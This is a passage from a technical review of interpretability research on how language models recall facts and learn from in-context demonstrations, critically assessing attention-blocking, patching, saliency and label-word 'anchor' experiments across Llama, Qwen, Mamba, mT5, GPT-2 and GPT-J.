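Raising the threshold from 40% to 50% shrinks the gap from 12 layers to 4 in Llama-3.2-3B, but the relation came first in all four models at every threshold from 20% to 50%.

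The copied vector contained a relation that the model then applied to a new subject. To check that it didn't just contain the other prompt's answer, Agarwal copied a vector from a prompt about the language of Japan into the one about the capital of France. At the best layer for the relation, the models gave answers like "French" in 79 to 86% of cases, and answers like "Japanese" in at most 11%. However, only three of the eight kinds of prompt ask for facts. The others ask for related words, such as plurals or opposites.

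Agarwal also replaced the vector at the subject token. This changed the answer in 90 to 100% of cases in the early and middle layers, but in only 2 to 4% in the late ones. The early result is expected, because replacing a vector in the first layers is almost the same as changing the word in the prompt. The late result shows that the last position no longer depends on the subject token by then. The drop happens at about the layers where the subject starts to switch in the table.

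Blocking experiments on newer transformers support the late dependence on the subject more clearly than the early dependence on the relation. Endy and colleagues found the late dependence again in Llama 3 and Mistral models, but they don't list the early one among the traits common to all the transformers they tested.

The causal mask probably contributes to the order of the steps in recall. In a diffusion language model, which fills in masked tokens, a subject can attend to words that come after it. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* reports that 84% of the first layer's effect on the answer remains when the subject tokens can attend only to the relation in that layer, and 21% remains when they can attend only to each other. In "Beats Music is owned by", such a model can bring information about the relation to "Music" before the MLP sublayers start to enrich that token's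 representation.

The account also covers only facts that the model must recall from its parameters. *What Survives When Activation Steering Is Used as Memory* (2026) tested Qwen2.5-1.5B with a fact stated in the prompt, that a dog is called Pepper. Blocking the last position's attention to "dog" in the question had no effect in any window of five layers. Blocking its attention to "Pepper" removed 59% of the benefit of having the fact in the prompt, but only in the last window, layers 23 to 27. The model evidently reads such an answer from where it appears in the prompt, partly through other tokens, and doesn't need to extract it from the subject.

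### Blocking edges in a model without attention

Mamba models have no ordinary attention. Each layer instead keeps a running state, which it updates at every token. Leaving out some details, one feature of a layer works like this:

$$h_i = A_i h_{i-1} + B_i u_i, \qquad y_i = C_i h_i$$

Here $u_i$ is the input at token $i$, $h_i$ the state and $y_i$ the output. $A_i$ determines how much of the old state remains, $B_i$ how the new input enters it, and $C_i$ what the layer reads from it. Substituting the first equation into itself repeatedly separates the contributions of the tokens:

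$$y_i = \sum_{j \le i} M_{ij}\, u_j, \qquad M_{ij} = C_i\, (A_i A_{i-1} \cdots A_{j+1})\, B_j$$

Like an attention weight, $M_{ij}$ determines how much token $i$ receives from token $j$. Endy and colleagues block an edge by setting its $M_{ij}$ to zero. For example, if every $A$ is 0.5 and every $B$ and $C$ is 1, "by" receives from "Beats", "Music", "is", "owned" and "by" with weights of 0.0625, 0.125, 0.25, 0.5 and 1. Blocking the subject, "Beats Music", sets the first two weights to zero. The others stay the same because the weights don't have to sum to one, whereas a transformer's softmax would rescale them.

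Mamba-2, the second version of the design, is mathematically equivalent to a form of attention without a softmax. Standard implementations get the same output faster without computing the full attention matrix, so Endy and colleagues had to rewrite the layer to compute the matrix before they could edit it.

This technique could become more useful as open models adopt layers similar to Mamba's. *What Survives When Activation Steering Is Used as Memory* reports that a single edge cannot be removed in Qwen3.5-2B's Gated DeltaNet layers, because they combine all past tokens into one state. But Mamba layers do this too, so a similar expansion might work for Gated DeltaNet layers.

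On the 672 facts that every model completed correctly, the subject mattered in the same way as in GPT-2. Blocking it reduced the probability of the right answer most at around 70% of the network's depth, in both versions of Mamba and at several sizes. The other results differed:

- **First token.** Blocking it had little effect in Mamba, which fits the explanation that attention sinks come from the softmax.
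- **Relation.** GPT-2 depended on the relation tokens in the very early layers, whereas the Mamba models depended on them only in later ones.
- **Last token.** Blocking the edge from the last token to itself mattered in Mamba-1, but not in Mamba-2 or GPT-2.

The result for the relation is weaker evidence than it looks. Mamba layers also contain a short convolution that mixes neighbouring tokens before they enter the state, and the block does not remove it. Relation tokens often come right before the last position, so "by" could still receive information about "owned" through the convolution in early layers.

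More strangely, when Endy and colleagues blocked the last-token edge in the last nine layers of Mamba-1, the probability of the right answer rose to nearly 1, whatever it had been before. They do not identify the cause. The edit may sharpen the whole output distribution, which would raise the probability of any answer that already ranks first.

They also blocked only some of the features between the subject and the last token. Blocking the third of features whose state decays most slowly had nearly the same effect as blocking all of them, while blocking the third whose state decays fastest had little or no effect. This is partly expected, since a feature whose state decays quickly can't carry much information across several tokens.

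### Early attention or early MLPs?

Choe and colleagues tested the role of early MLP sublayers in 17 models from the GPT, Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families. They used samples of 100 facts that the models completed correctly and intervened at the last subject token. Their main conclusion is that the Qwen models rely more on early attention than on early MLPs, but their three experiments don't all support it.

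The first experiment used causal tracing, restoring one sublayer's output at a time. In GPT-2 and Llama, early MLP outputs restored the answer best. In Qwen and the Qwen-based DeepSeek models, early attention outputs also had a large effect.

In the second experiment, they restored the subject's vector but kept one sublayer disturbed. For each model, they chose the layers where the effects of attention and of the MLPs were most concentrated. The table gives the share of the restored effect that disappeared:

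| Model | Attention disturbed | MLP disturbed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 31.3% | 69.5% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 10.8% | 89.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 8.3% | 83.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | −0.1% | 83.6% |

By this measure, the MLP matters far more than attention in every model, and attention matters least in the two models where it supposedly dominates. Choe and colleagues argue that the test underestimates attention because information can bypass a disturbed attention sublayer.

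They therefore set the outputs of five consecutive sublayers to zero and measured how many words related to the subject remained in its vector. In Qwen-2.5-1.5B, this rate dropped substantially when they zeroed early attention sublayers. But the rate counts only words that vocabulary projection can detect, so it doesn't show whether the model still gives the right answer.

Even if attention matters more than the second experiment suggests, the MLPs still have a large effect. When Kukreja and colleagues deleted early MLP outputs at the subject in five models, including Qwen2.5-7B, the score of the right answer fell by between 3.10 and 5.46. If the other scores stayed the same, even the smallest of these drops would divide the odds of the right answer by about 22. The safest reading is that Qwen needs both early attention and early MLPs.

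The pattern isn't consistent within model families either. Llama-3.2-3B behaved more like Qwen in the third experiment, and early attention also contributed in GPT-2 Large. The DeepSeek models are Qwen and Llama models with further training, so they aren't independent evidence, and they mostly resembled the models they came from.

Choe and colleagues tested two explanations for the difference:

- **Tokenisation.** Early attention might matter because it gathers the pieces of a name. But the difference between the families remained with 100 subjects that were only one token long. The token right after the subject became more important in all the models.
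- **Architecture.** No single feature separated the groups. Llama-3.1-8B has wider MLPs than either size of Qwen in the comparison, and GPT-2 XL has narrower ones, yet both rely on early MLPs. The number of attention heads and the size of the vocabulary don't explain the difference, and Llama uses the same type of attention as Qwen.

Newer findings on when enrichment happens also seem to conflict. In Llama-3.1-8B, Kukreja and colleagues found that MLP outputs favoured the subject's own attributes most clearly at layer 30 of 32, excluding the final layer. Yet Hochman and colleagues found that the same model needed to process the subject only up to about layer 5 on average, and Qwen3 8B up to about layer 8 of 36. Vocabulary projection works better in late layers, which could explain much of the difference. The late MLP outputs may also add attributes too late to affect the answer.

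Hochman and colleagues' results complicate the idea that the model first enriches the subject's vector and then extracts information from it. They gave the later layers the finished subject vector, but replaced the subject with a different one in all earlier layers. The answer was then wrong for 44.5% of the prompts in Llama and 56% in Qwen, so other tokens must often use information from the subject before its vector is finished. In about 15% of cases, some of that information had to leave the subject in the first layer.

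### Other languages

Fierro and colleagues tested recall in English and up to ten other languages, depending on the model. They studied XGLM and EuroLLM, which predict the next token, and mT5, which encodes the whole prompt before a separate decoder answers. For each language, they kept only facts that the model knew in that language. This excluded some languages, such as Japanese for XGLM, which completed only six Japanese prompts correctly.

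The late dependence on the subject was similar across languages and models. The pattern for the other tokens was less simple than in GPT-2. In XGLM, they mattered most in the early layers but stayed important to the end. In EuroLLM and mT5, they mattered in the early layers and again in the late ones. Blocking attention to these tokens can't show what causes the second peak, because they indicate both the relation and the language of the answer.

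To separate the two, Fierro and colleagues ran their patching experiment on the last position at every layer. Their examples show what different answers would reveal:

| Vector from | Copied into | Answer | What the vector determines |
|---|---|---|---|
| The capital of France is | The language spoken in Germany is | Berlin | The relation, but not yet the answer |
| France's capital is | El idioma oficial de Francia es | París, in Spanish | The relation, but not yet the language |
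| France's capital is | La capital de Alemania es | Berlin, in English | The relation and the language, but not yet the answer |

In XGLM and EuroLLM, the relation took effect first, then the language, and finally the answer. The language arrived right before extraction, so it could account for at least part of the late peak in EuroLLM. In mT5, the relation and the language arrived at about the same layers. Fierro and colleagues suggest this is because its decoder can read the same finished encoding of the prompt at every layer, so it does not need to collect the two at different times.

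Causal tracing gave different results for the subject in each model. In EuroLLM, early MLP outputs at the last subject token had a strong effect. In mT5, the effect extended through all encoder layers, and the first subject token mattered almost as much as the last. XGLM was a clear exception. It has the same general design as GPT-2, but neither its MLPs nor its attention had such an effect, even in English.

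The models also differed in how they extracted the answer. In XGLM and EuroLLM, the late MLP sublayers often extract it, and causal tracing confirmed that these sublayers matter in both models. In mT5, the answer came mainly from cross-attention, through which the decoder reads the encoded prompt.

### Questions with two steps

To complete "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", a model can work out that John Lennon performed "Imagine" and then recall that Yoko Ono was his wife. In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) collected 82,020 such questions and tested six Llama and Pythia models. They excluded questions that a model could still answer when either the song or the word "performer" was removed, since it might be using a shortcut.

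To test whether the vector at "Imagine" carried information about Lennon, they used Patchscopes, which copies the vector into a second prompt. That prompt describes a series of named people and things, and they checked whether the model went on to write about Lennon. This worked for 41% to 78% of the questions, depending on the model and on whether it had answered correctly. Patchscopes can find information that vocabulary projection misses, but the model keeps processing the vector in the second prompt and may do part of the look-up there.

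For correct answers in Llama 3 8B, which has 32 layers, the steps occurred in the expected order:

| Step | First layer, on average |
|---|---|
| Lennon is readable at "Imagine" | 8.9 |
| Information moves from "Imagine" to the last position | 10.2 |
| Ono is readable at the last position | 13.5 |

The first relation ("performer of") comes before the subject here, unlike in "Beats Music is owned by", so the model can identify Lennon at the song's title and pass that information to later tokens.

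Attention knockout provided part of the evidence for the middle step. Biran and colleagues blocked the edge from "Imagine" to the last position in windows of seven layers. Together, this and two other methods detected a transfer for 78 to 97% of the correctly answered questions, a generous count because a positive result from any one method was enough.

A model may know both facts and still fail to combine them. Biran and colleagues suspected that it sometimes identifies Lennon too late, when the remaining layers no longer contain the fact about his wife. In Llama 3 8B, intermediate answers like Lennon became readable at layer 11.9 on average when the final answer was wrong, three layers later than when it was right. But the difference was smaller in the other models, and in two of them the intermediate answer became readable slightly earlier when the final answer was wrong.

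They tested the idea more directly with back-patching. They took a vector from a later layer and inserted it at an earlier layer in the same position, so that the model applied the layers in between a second time. For 32 to 66% of the questions that a model had answered wrongly, at least one such change produced the right answer.

These percentages are hard to interpret because a 32-layer model has nearly 500 pairs of a later and an earlier layer, and a question counted as a success if any one pair produced the right answer. The model might have answered some questions correctly after the same number of random changes. Back-patching shows that the model can often reach the right answer with the knowledge it has, but it is weaker evidence that lateness caused the error.

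The last step also differs from the original account. In all six models, on correctly answered questions, an MLP output at the last position had the model's answer as its top word more often than an attention output did. In Llama 2 13B, MLP outputs did so for 68.5% of these questions and attention outputs for 28.8%.

### The same steps by another method

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found a similar two-step process in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model that Anthropic released in 2024. They used attribution graphs, a method from the companion paper *Circuit Tracing*. The method replaces the model's MLP neurons with a larger set of features, here 30 million, many of which respond to a recognisable concept. The graph shows how the features active in one prompt influence each other and the answer.

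For the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", features for Dallas activated features for Texas. The Texas features combined with features for saying a capital to produce "Austin". The graph also contained a shortcut from Dallas to Austin.

The researchers then changed these features in Claude itself. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for saying a capital, it gave answers that weren't capitals. When they replaced the Texas features with California features, it answered "Sacramento". This is stronger evidence for an intermediate step than reading Texas from a vector, because swapping the features for one state with those for another changed the answer to match.

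Lindsey and colleagues also compared prompts in English, French and Chinese that ask for the opposite of "small". Of the 27 features in the shared parts of the graphs, 20 were active in all three languages. The researchers could change the operation (from opposite to synonym), the word or the language separately, which agrees with Fierro and colleagues' finding that the relation and the language are separable. However, Claude's language features were active at the last position in the first few layers, whereas the language took effect late in XGLM and EuroLLM. Both findings can be right, since a feature can be present long before the model uses it.

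Attribution graphs and attention knockout have almost opposite limitations. An attribution graph shows which concepts influence each other, which attention knockout can't, but it takes the attention weights as given, so it can't show whether the relation determines where the heads attend, a central question about guided lookup. In the "small" example, a key step seemed to work by changing attention, and the graph didn't show it. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published examples are among the successes.

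### Which parts held where

A dash means that the studies above provide no direct evidence on that claim.

| Models or questions | Relation before subject | Last subject token is central | Early MLPs enrich the subject | Attention extracts the answer late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | Yes | Yes | Mostly; early attention matters more in one model | Subject needed until late; attention's share unclear |
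| Qwen2.5 | Yes | Yes | Yes, with help from early attention | Subject needed until late; attention's share unclear |
| XGLM | Yes, by patching | No | No | Late, but often by MLPs |
| EuroLLM | Yes, by patching | Yes | Yes | Late, but often by MLPs |
| mT5 | Relation before answer, together with the language | Yes, but the first is almost as important | MLPs matter in all encoder layers | Yes, by cross-attention |
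| Mamba | No, but the test may miss early transfer | – | – | Subject needed until late, without ordinary attention |
| Diffusion language models | No, the subject reads the relation in the first layer | – | Yes | – |
| Two-step questions | – | Yes, for the first step | First step done early; sublayers not separated | Late, but more often by MLPs |

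## What is the evidence that label words gather and pass on the demonstrations?

Wang and colleagues describe in-context learning as a two-stage process that resembles factual recall. In recall, the last subject token builds up information in the early layers, and the last position reads it later. They give the subject token's role to the label words, which they call anchors. Their gathering hypothesis is that label words collect information from the demonstrations in shallow layers. Their reading hypothesis is that the last position extracts this information from them in deep layers to make the prediction.

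In the sentiment prompt, "Positive" would gather information from "A warm and funny film" and "Negative" from "Two hours of tedium". The final "Sentiment:" would then draw on both to label the new review. The causal mask allows this, but it also allows the colon before a label and the line break after it to gather the same information, so word order alone doesn't show that the label word does so.

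Wang and colleagues worked mainly with GPT-2 and four classification datasets: SST-2 (film review sentiment), TREC (question types), AGNews (news topics) and EmoC (emotions in dialogues). Their prompts had one demonstration per class, in random order.

### Estimating the importance of an edge

The two hypotheses came from a saliency score, which estimates how much each attention edge matters without blocking it. Let $\alpha_{ij}^{h}$ be the weight with which position $i$ reads position $j$ in head $h$ of layer $\ell$, and let $\mathcal{L}$ be the loss, which falls as the probability of the right label rises. The score is

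$$I_\ell(i,j) = \sum_h \left| \alpha_{ij}^{h}\, \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \alpha_{ij}^{h}} \right|$$

Multiplying the gradient by the weight gives a first-order estimate of how much the loss would change if the weight fell to zero. *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?* (2019) uses the same kind of estimate to decide which whole attention heads to remove first.

Suppose that in one head the last position gives "Positive" a weight of 0.3, with a gradient of −2, and gives the first token a weight of 0.6, with a gradient of 0.05. The scores are 0.6 and 0.03, so the edge to "Positive" scores 20 times as high although its weight is half as large. Removing that edge should raise the loss by about 0.6, which would lower a probability of 0.5 for the right label to about 0.27. The score is an absolute value, so an edge that pushes the model towards the wrong label scores as high as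 one that helps by the same amount.

The score is still used to trace information between parts of a prompt, as in *METER* (2026), which evaluates causal reasoning in language models. But the score has several weaknesses as a substitute for blocking.

Like any gradient measure, a saliency score extrapolates from a tiny change to a complete removal. Zhang and Wang studied the same kind of approximation for activation patching in *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026), using models with up to nine billion parameters. Most of the error came from how the rest of the network responds to the change. When the second-order term is about as large as the first-order estimate, the estimate can even have the wrong sign. They didn't test individual attention weights, but a saliency score ignores the same second-order term.

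The score also corresponds to zeroing a weight after the softmax. Masking an edge before the softmax frees its attention for other tokens, which may deliver the same information. Let $g_k$ be the gradient of some output with respect to the weight on token $k$. The gradient with respect to the raw score $s_j$, from which the softmax computes the weights, is then

$$\frac{\partial z}{\partial s_j} = \alpha_j \Big( g_j - \sum_k \alpha_k\, g_k \Big)$$

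where $z$ is the output. If a head divides its attention among several "Positive" labels that all have the same effect, the two terms in brackets nearly cancel, even though each $g$ is large. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) calls this attention self-repair. In such a case every one of these edges has a high saliency score, but masking any single one of them would change little.

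The score may be similar to the attention weight, which is one of its two factors. *Don't Take Things Out of Context* (2025) visually compared the two on selected problems, some answered correctly and some wrongly, and found very similar patterns after setting the attention to the first token to zero.

### How the scores change with depth

Wang and colleagues averaged the saliency scores over three groups of edges in each layer. With label words at positions $p_1, \dots, p_C$ and the last position at $q$, the averages are:

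| Average | Edges it covers | In the sentiment prompt |
|---|---|---|
| $S_{wp}$, text to label | From every earlier token to each $p_k$ | "funny" to "Positive" |
| $S_{pq}$, label to last position | From each $p_k$ to $q$ | "Positive" to the final colon |
| $S_{ww}$, all others | Every other pair of different positions | "warm" to "funny" |

In the shallow layers, the text-to-label average was high and the label-to-last average was low. In the deep layers, the label-to-last average became the largest of the three. Both were usually above the third average, which covered all other edges. The pattern was similar on all four datasets and remained with two demonstrations per class.

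Part of the pattern in the deep layers follows from the transformer's architecture. The model makes its prediction using only the final layer's output at the last position, so in that layer, edges into any other position have a gradient of exactly zero. The text-to-label average must therefore fall to zero by the final layer, whether or not the label words gather information from the demonstrations.

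The average for all other edges must also become small. For example, a prompt of 37 tokens with label words at positions 9 and 18 has 666 pairs of different positions. Of these, 25 lead from earlier text to a label word, 2 lead from a label word to the last position, and 639 are other edges. Only 34 of those 639 lead to the last position. If every edge into the last position scored 1 in the final layer and every other edge scored 0, the label-to-last average would be 1 and the average for all other edges 0.05. The label words would seem to matter 19 times as much, even though the last position depended equally on every token.

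A fairer test compares label words with the other tokens that the last position attends to. *Distributed Rule Vectors is A Key Mechanism* (Zheng, Ma and colleagues, 2024) makes this comparison in LLaMA-7B, a 2023 model, using prompts such as "China->Beijing, Japan->Tokyo". In a middle layer, the highest-scoring edges into the last position came from the demonstration answers, ahead of the questions, arrows and separators. The paper's version of the score sums the heads before taking the absolute value, so heads with opposite effects cancel out.

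In the original results, the shallow layers are more informative because nothing in the design forces the text-to-label average to be high there. But this average covers every token before the label word, including template tokens and earlier demonstrations, so it shows only that label words depend on earlier text, not that each one summarises its own review.

### Cutting label words off from earlier text

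Wang and colleagues tested whether label words gather information from the demonstrations by blocking the label words' attention to all earlier tokens in five layers. They then measured how often the model still chose the same label (label loyalty) and how far its five most likely next tokens stayed the same (word loyalty).

| Isolated layers | GPT-2, label loyalty | GPT-2, word loyalty | GPT-J, label loyalty | GPT-J, word loyalty |
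|---|---|---|---|---|
| First five | 44.03% | 6.30% | 62.13% | 53.77% |
| Last five | 99.61% | 99.52% | 99.01% | 97.76% |

Isolating the label words in the first five layers changed the output drastically in GPT-2 and considerably in GPT-J. Isolating them in the last five layers, or in a larger number of deep layers, changed almost nothing.

As with the saliency scores, the contrast between early and late layers is weaker evidence than it appears, because isolating almost any token would have a smaller effect near the end of the network. Isolating a label word in the final layer can't affect the prediction, because no later layer uses the result. Isolating it one layer earlier can matter only if the last position attends to the label word in the final layer.

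The better control is to isolate randomly chosen non-label words in the same early layers. This also stops tokens from attending to earlier text, but it had a smaller effect than isolating label words. A few tokens losing their context therefore doesn't explain all the damage. The label words depend more than typical words on early access to previous text, or the prediction depends more on the label words.

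It is less clear what information the label words need from that text. An isolated "Positive" loses access to its review and to "Review:" and "Sentiment:", which indicate that it is an answer in a list of labelled examples. In GPT-2, a word loyalty of 6.30% means that the five most likely tokens changed almost entirely. A model that had lost only the link between reviews and labels might still answer with a label word, so GPT-2 often seems to have lost information about the format too.

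GPT-J gives cleaner evidence. It kept over half of the overlap between the two lists, so it presumably still recognised the format more often, yet it changed its label for 38% of the inputs. But the block removed the format and the content together, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

### A model that has to learn the labels from the prompt

With labels such as "Positive" and "Negative", a model can classify a new review without learning much from the demonstrations, because it already learned the words' meanings in pretraining. Wang and colleagues therefore repeated the tests with the arbitrary labels "A" and "B". GPT-2 and GPT-J did about as well as random guessing, so the researchers used LLaMA-33B, a larger model from 2023. With eight demonstrations per class, it reached 83.0% accuracy on SST-2.

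Isolating the label words in the first five layers again had a larger effect than isolating them in the last five, or isolating non-label words in either group of layers. This supports the gathering hypothesis more strongly than the same result with ordinary labels. The letter "A" has no sentiment, so the model must connect it with one kind of review somewhere in the computation. The label words are a natural place to do this once information from their reviews has reached them.

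However, the test used one model and one dataset, and isolation still removed the template along with the reviews. LLaMA-33B's high accuracy also matters, because it means the model had clearly learned the task from its prompt. In the main experiments, GPT-2 classified only about half of the inputs correctly, so those experiments partly traced how a model makes poor guesses.

### Attention that predicts the answer

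To test the reading hypothesis, Wang and colleagues measured whether the last position's attention to each label word predicts which label the model will choose. They didn't block any edges in this test. In each layer, they summed the last position's attention to each label word across all heads and used the sums as a classifier's scores. They compared these scores with the model's choices, right or wrong.

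The measure was the AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. For the label "Positive", it is the probability that the model attends more to that word on a randomly chosen input it answers with "Positive" than on a randomly chosen input it answers differently. An AUC of 0.5 means attention predicts the answer no better than chance, and 1 means it separates the two groups of inputs perfectly.

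Suppose the attention on "Positive" is 0.30, 0.22 and 0.15 for three inputs that the model labels positive, and 0.20 and 0.10 for two that it labels negative. Attention on "Positive" is higher for the positive input in five of the six possible positive-negative pairs, so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. The AUC depends only on the order of the attention values, so a head that always gives one label word extra attention, for instance because that word comes later in the prompt, doesn't distort the result.

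Averaged over the four datasets, the AUC was about 0.8 in the deep layers of both GPT-2 and GPT-J. To show where in the network the relationship builds up, the researchers also added up the part of the AUC above chance from layer 1 to layer $\ell$, as a share of the total over all $N$ layers:

$$R_\ell = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{\ell} (\text{AUC}_i - 0.5)}{\sum_{i=1}^{N} (\text{AUC}_i - 0.5)}$$

This share stayed near zero in the first few layers and rose mainly in the middle and later ones. LLaMA-33B also had higher AUC values in its deep layers. Wang and colleagues describe $R_\ell$ as the contribution of attention up to layer $\ell$, but it is a running total of correlations, so a layer can increase it without influencing the answer.

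Attention could also result from the prediction instead of causing it. Suppose the middle layers have already written "Positive" into the vector at the last position, perhaps just from the wording of the new review. Deep heads that attend to tokens similar to the current vector would then attend to the label word "Positive". The AUC would be high, and highest in deep layers, even if the prediction no longer depended on the label word.

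Blocking the edges from the label words to the last position would distinguish these explanations, but Wang and colleagues don't report this experiment. Their isolation test provides only indirect support. If cutting label words off from earlier text changes the answer, some later position must use the label words, but it needn't be the last position or use them in the deep layers.

*Contextualize-then-Aggregate* (Bakalova, Veitsman and colleagues, 2025) and *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) later intervened on this step more directly. Zheng and colleagues also used activation patching to check their saliency results. They copied the vectors at the answers from a normal prompt into a prompt with random answers. On a task of labelling strings of letters as short or long, this gave 66% accuracy, compared with 78% for the normal prompt and 50% for guessing. The later layers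 evidently use much of the information at the answer positions, although the experiment doesn't show which positions read it.

### Training attention towards the right labels

If attention to a label word influences the choice of that label, changing the attention should change the answers. In *Mechanistic Fine-tuning for In-context Learning*, Cho, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained models to change this attention, using prompts with four demonstrations. They selected heads whose attention from the last position was already concentrated on label words. The training rewarded these heads for attending to the right label and penalised them for attending to wrong ones. It changed only the matrices that produce queries and keys, and never used the model's output.

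Training on 512 examples per dataset raised average accuracy over eight datasets from 50.13% to 67.74% in GPT-2 and from 66.60% to 80.20% in the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3. The researchers did not change the value matrices, so the improvement had to start with changes in where the heads attended.

This shows that attention to label words can control the answer, but the models had also been trained on the right labels for each task. The untrained model may reach its answers in other ways. More attention to the right label also wasn't always better. With the reward alone, Llama 3's accuracy was 63.54%, lower than before training, and with the penalty alone it fell to 58.79%. Cho and colleagues attribute this to the number of heads that focus on label words. The reward increases that number and the penalty reduces it, and the model also needs heads that do other things.

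An attention measure can also improve without a matching improvement in behaviour. In *Attention Sensitivity Is Not Enough*, He and Hu (2026) trained Llama-2-7B to maximise the difference in the last position's attention between prompts with correct and incorrect demonstrations. The measure rose from 0.516 to 1.413, just below its maximum of about 1.414. On a question-answering test, the model still did no better with correct demonstrations than with incorrect ones, and its accuracy on a general-knowledge test fell from 37.1% to 27.9%. The attention had moved mostly to formatting and the demonstrations' text instead of the labels.

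The result is not entirely clear-cut. Correct demonstrations gave almost no benefit to any version of the model on the question-answering test. On an easier test with arbitrary labels, they raised the trained model's accuracy by 35.2 percentage points over swapped ones, slightly more than the 30.6 points before training. Still, the study shows that attention can respond strongly to the demonstrations without going to the label words.

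### Re-weighting the label words

Wang and colleagues present three applications of their account as further evidence. One of them, anchor re-weighting, adjusts the very edges that the reading hypothesis concerns. It starts from an analogy with logistic regression. In a single head with queries of length $d_h$, the softmax denominator cancels when one divides the attention on one label word by the attention on another:

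$$\log \frac{\alpha_{q p_i}}{\alpha_{q p_C}} = \frac{(k_{p_i} - k_{p_C}) \cdot q_q}{\sqrt{d_h}}$$

Here $q_q$ is the query at the last position, and $k_{p_i}$ and $k_{p_C}$ are the keys at the two label words. If we treat the attention weights as label probabilities, this is a logistic regression without the usual constant term, in which the query is the input and the difference between the keys gives the coefficients. Adding a constant $\beta_i$ is the same as multiplying the attention on label word $i$ by $e^{\beta_i}$, so a constant of 0.7 roughly doubles it.

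The researchers learned a separate constant for every label word in every head and layer, using extra labelled examples, while the rest of GPT-2 stayed fixed. They compared the results with ordinary prompts:

| Method | SST-2 | TREC | AGNews | EmoC | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One demonstration per class | 61.28% | 57.56% | 73.32% | 15.44% | 51.90% |
| Five per class (three for AGNews) | 64.75% | 60.40% | 52.52% | 9.80% | 46.87% |
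| One per class, with re-weighting | 90.07% | 60.92% | 81.94% | 41.64% | 68.64% |

The average gain of 16.7 percentage points shows that the edges from label words to the last position can have a large effect on the answer. Because this gain comes from an intervention, it goes beyond the AUC result. Adding more demonstrations didn't help GPT-2 in the same way.

But SST-2 and EmoC account for 82% of the total gain. The original accuracy on EmoC was well below the 25% expected from guessing among four labels, so the model must have systematically favoured labels that were usually wrong. Reducing the attention on an over-used label would correct such a bias without improving how the model compares the new input with the demonstrations. The constants can also strengthen heads that already distinguish the classes well. The accuracy figures don't show how much each effect contributed.

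GPT-2 has 48 layers with 25 heads each, so the method learns 1,200 constants per label word. With that many constants, training can find an effective way to control the output even if the model normally makes little use of that method of control. Learning constants for other tokens as well, such as the colons in the template, would have shown whether label words are special.

Another application uses the keys to predict which classes the model will confuse. If two label words have similar keys, the last position will give them similar attention, and the model should tend to confuse their classes. Wang and colleagues compared the distances between keys with GPT-2's actual confusions on TREC, counting only the directions in which the queries vary most. The method correctly identified "Description" and "Entity" as the most confused pair and did fairly well on other highly confused pairs. But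 TREC has only 15 pairs of classes, and they compared the results by eye. Classes with similar meanings might also have similar keys but be hard to tell apart for reasons unrelated to the keys.

### Keeping only the label words and the template

If the label words have gathered the information the model needs, the reviews should then be unnecessary. Wang and colleagues processed the demonstrations once, stored the vectors at selected tokens in every layer, and gave the model only these vectors and each new input. This is similar to blocking the new input's attention to all the other demonstration tokens in every layer. Unlike the isolation test, this test lets the label words attend to their reviews first.

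With only the stored vectors of the label words, the model favoured common words such as "the" over the labels, so the researchers also kept the vectors of the template tokens. They compared this combination with two alternatives. One gave the model the label words and template as plain text, without the reviews, so their vectors couldn't contain information from the reviews. The other kept the stored template vectors but replaced the label words' vectors with those of randomly chosen other words. They also reported the best of 20 such random selections, judged by label loyalty.

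| What the model receives | GPT-2, accuracy | GPT-2, label loyalty | GPT-J, accuracy | GPT-J, label loyalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full demonstrations | 51.90% | 100% | 56.82% | 100% |
| Stored label and template vectors | 45.04% | 79.47% | 55.59% | 89.06% |
| Labels and template as plain text | 38.77% | 51.05% | 40.83% | 53.45% |
| Stored template vectors and random words | 39.96% | 48.96% | 31.51% | 49.03% |
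| The same, best of 20 selections | 41.72% | 57.52% | 52.34% | 71.10% |

The comparison with plain text best tests the gathering hypothesis, because the tokens are the same in both cases but only the stored vectors can contain information from the reviews. In GPT-J, including the reviews raises accuracy from 40.83% to 56.82%, and the stored vectors preserve 92% of this gain, compared with only 48% in GPT-2.

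Wang and colleagues describe the loss from compression as negligible. That is reasonable for GPT-J, which lost 1.2 percentage points, but not for GPT-2, which lost 6.9. GPT-2 seems to depend on information from the demonstrations that isn't in the label and template vectors, or on access to the demonstrations after it has processed the new input. Compression gave a speed-up of 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on the model and the dataset.

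The best random selection also came close in GPT-J, with an accuracy of 52.34%. The researchers picked it from 20 attempts by its results, so it overstates how well a typical random selection performs. Its word loyalty was only 11.36%, compared with 75.04% for the label words, so the model's most likely next tokens were mostly different. But its accuracy suggests that useful information about the demonstrations isn't confined to the label words.

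The template vectors probably hold some of this information. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model needs them to determine what kind of word to produce, but a colon after a review can also gather information from that review. *Revisiting In-context Learning Inference Circuit in Large Language Models* (2024) found that the token just before the label encodes the input text better than the label word does. *Identifying and Analyzing Performance-Critical Tokens in Large Language Models* (2024) found that removing the template tokens from the demonstrations usually reduces accuracy by a large amount.

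## Which parts of the demonstrations does the prediction depend on?

The original anchor experiments blocked attention from the label words to earlier text, but still let the last position attend to the label words. Later studies blocked attention from the last position to the label words, as well as many other connections, mostly in newer models. Their results consistently show that the last position takes information from the label words, but differ on how much of the benefit of demonstrations comes through this route and on what the template tokens contribute.

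### A circuit with three steps

*Revisiting In-context Learning Inference Circuit in Large Language Models* proposes that a model classifies a new text in three steps. In the sentiment prompt, they would be:

1. The colon before each label gathers information from the review in front of it. The final colon does the same for the new review.
2. Each label word copies information from the colon before it, so the vector at "Positive" combines the meaning of the label with that of its review.
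3. The final colon attends to the label words whose copied information resembles the new review, and copies the label from them.

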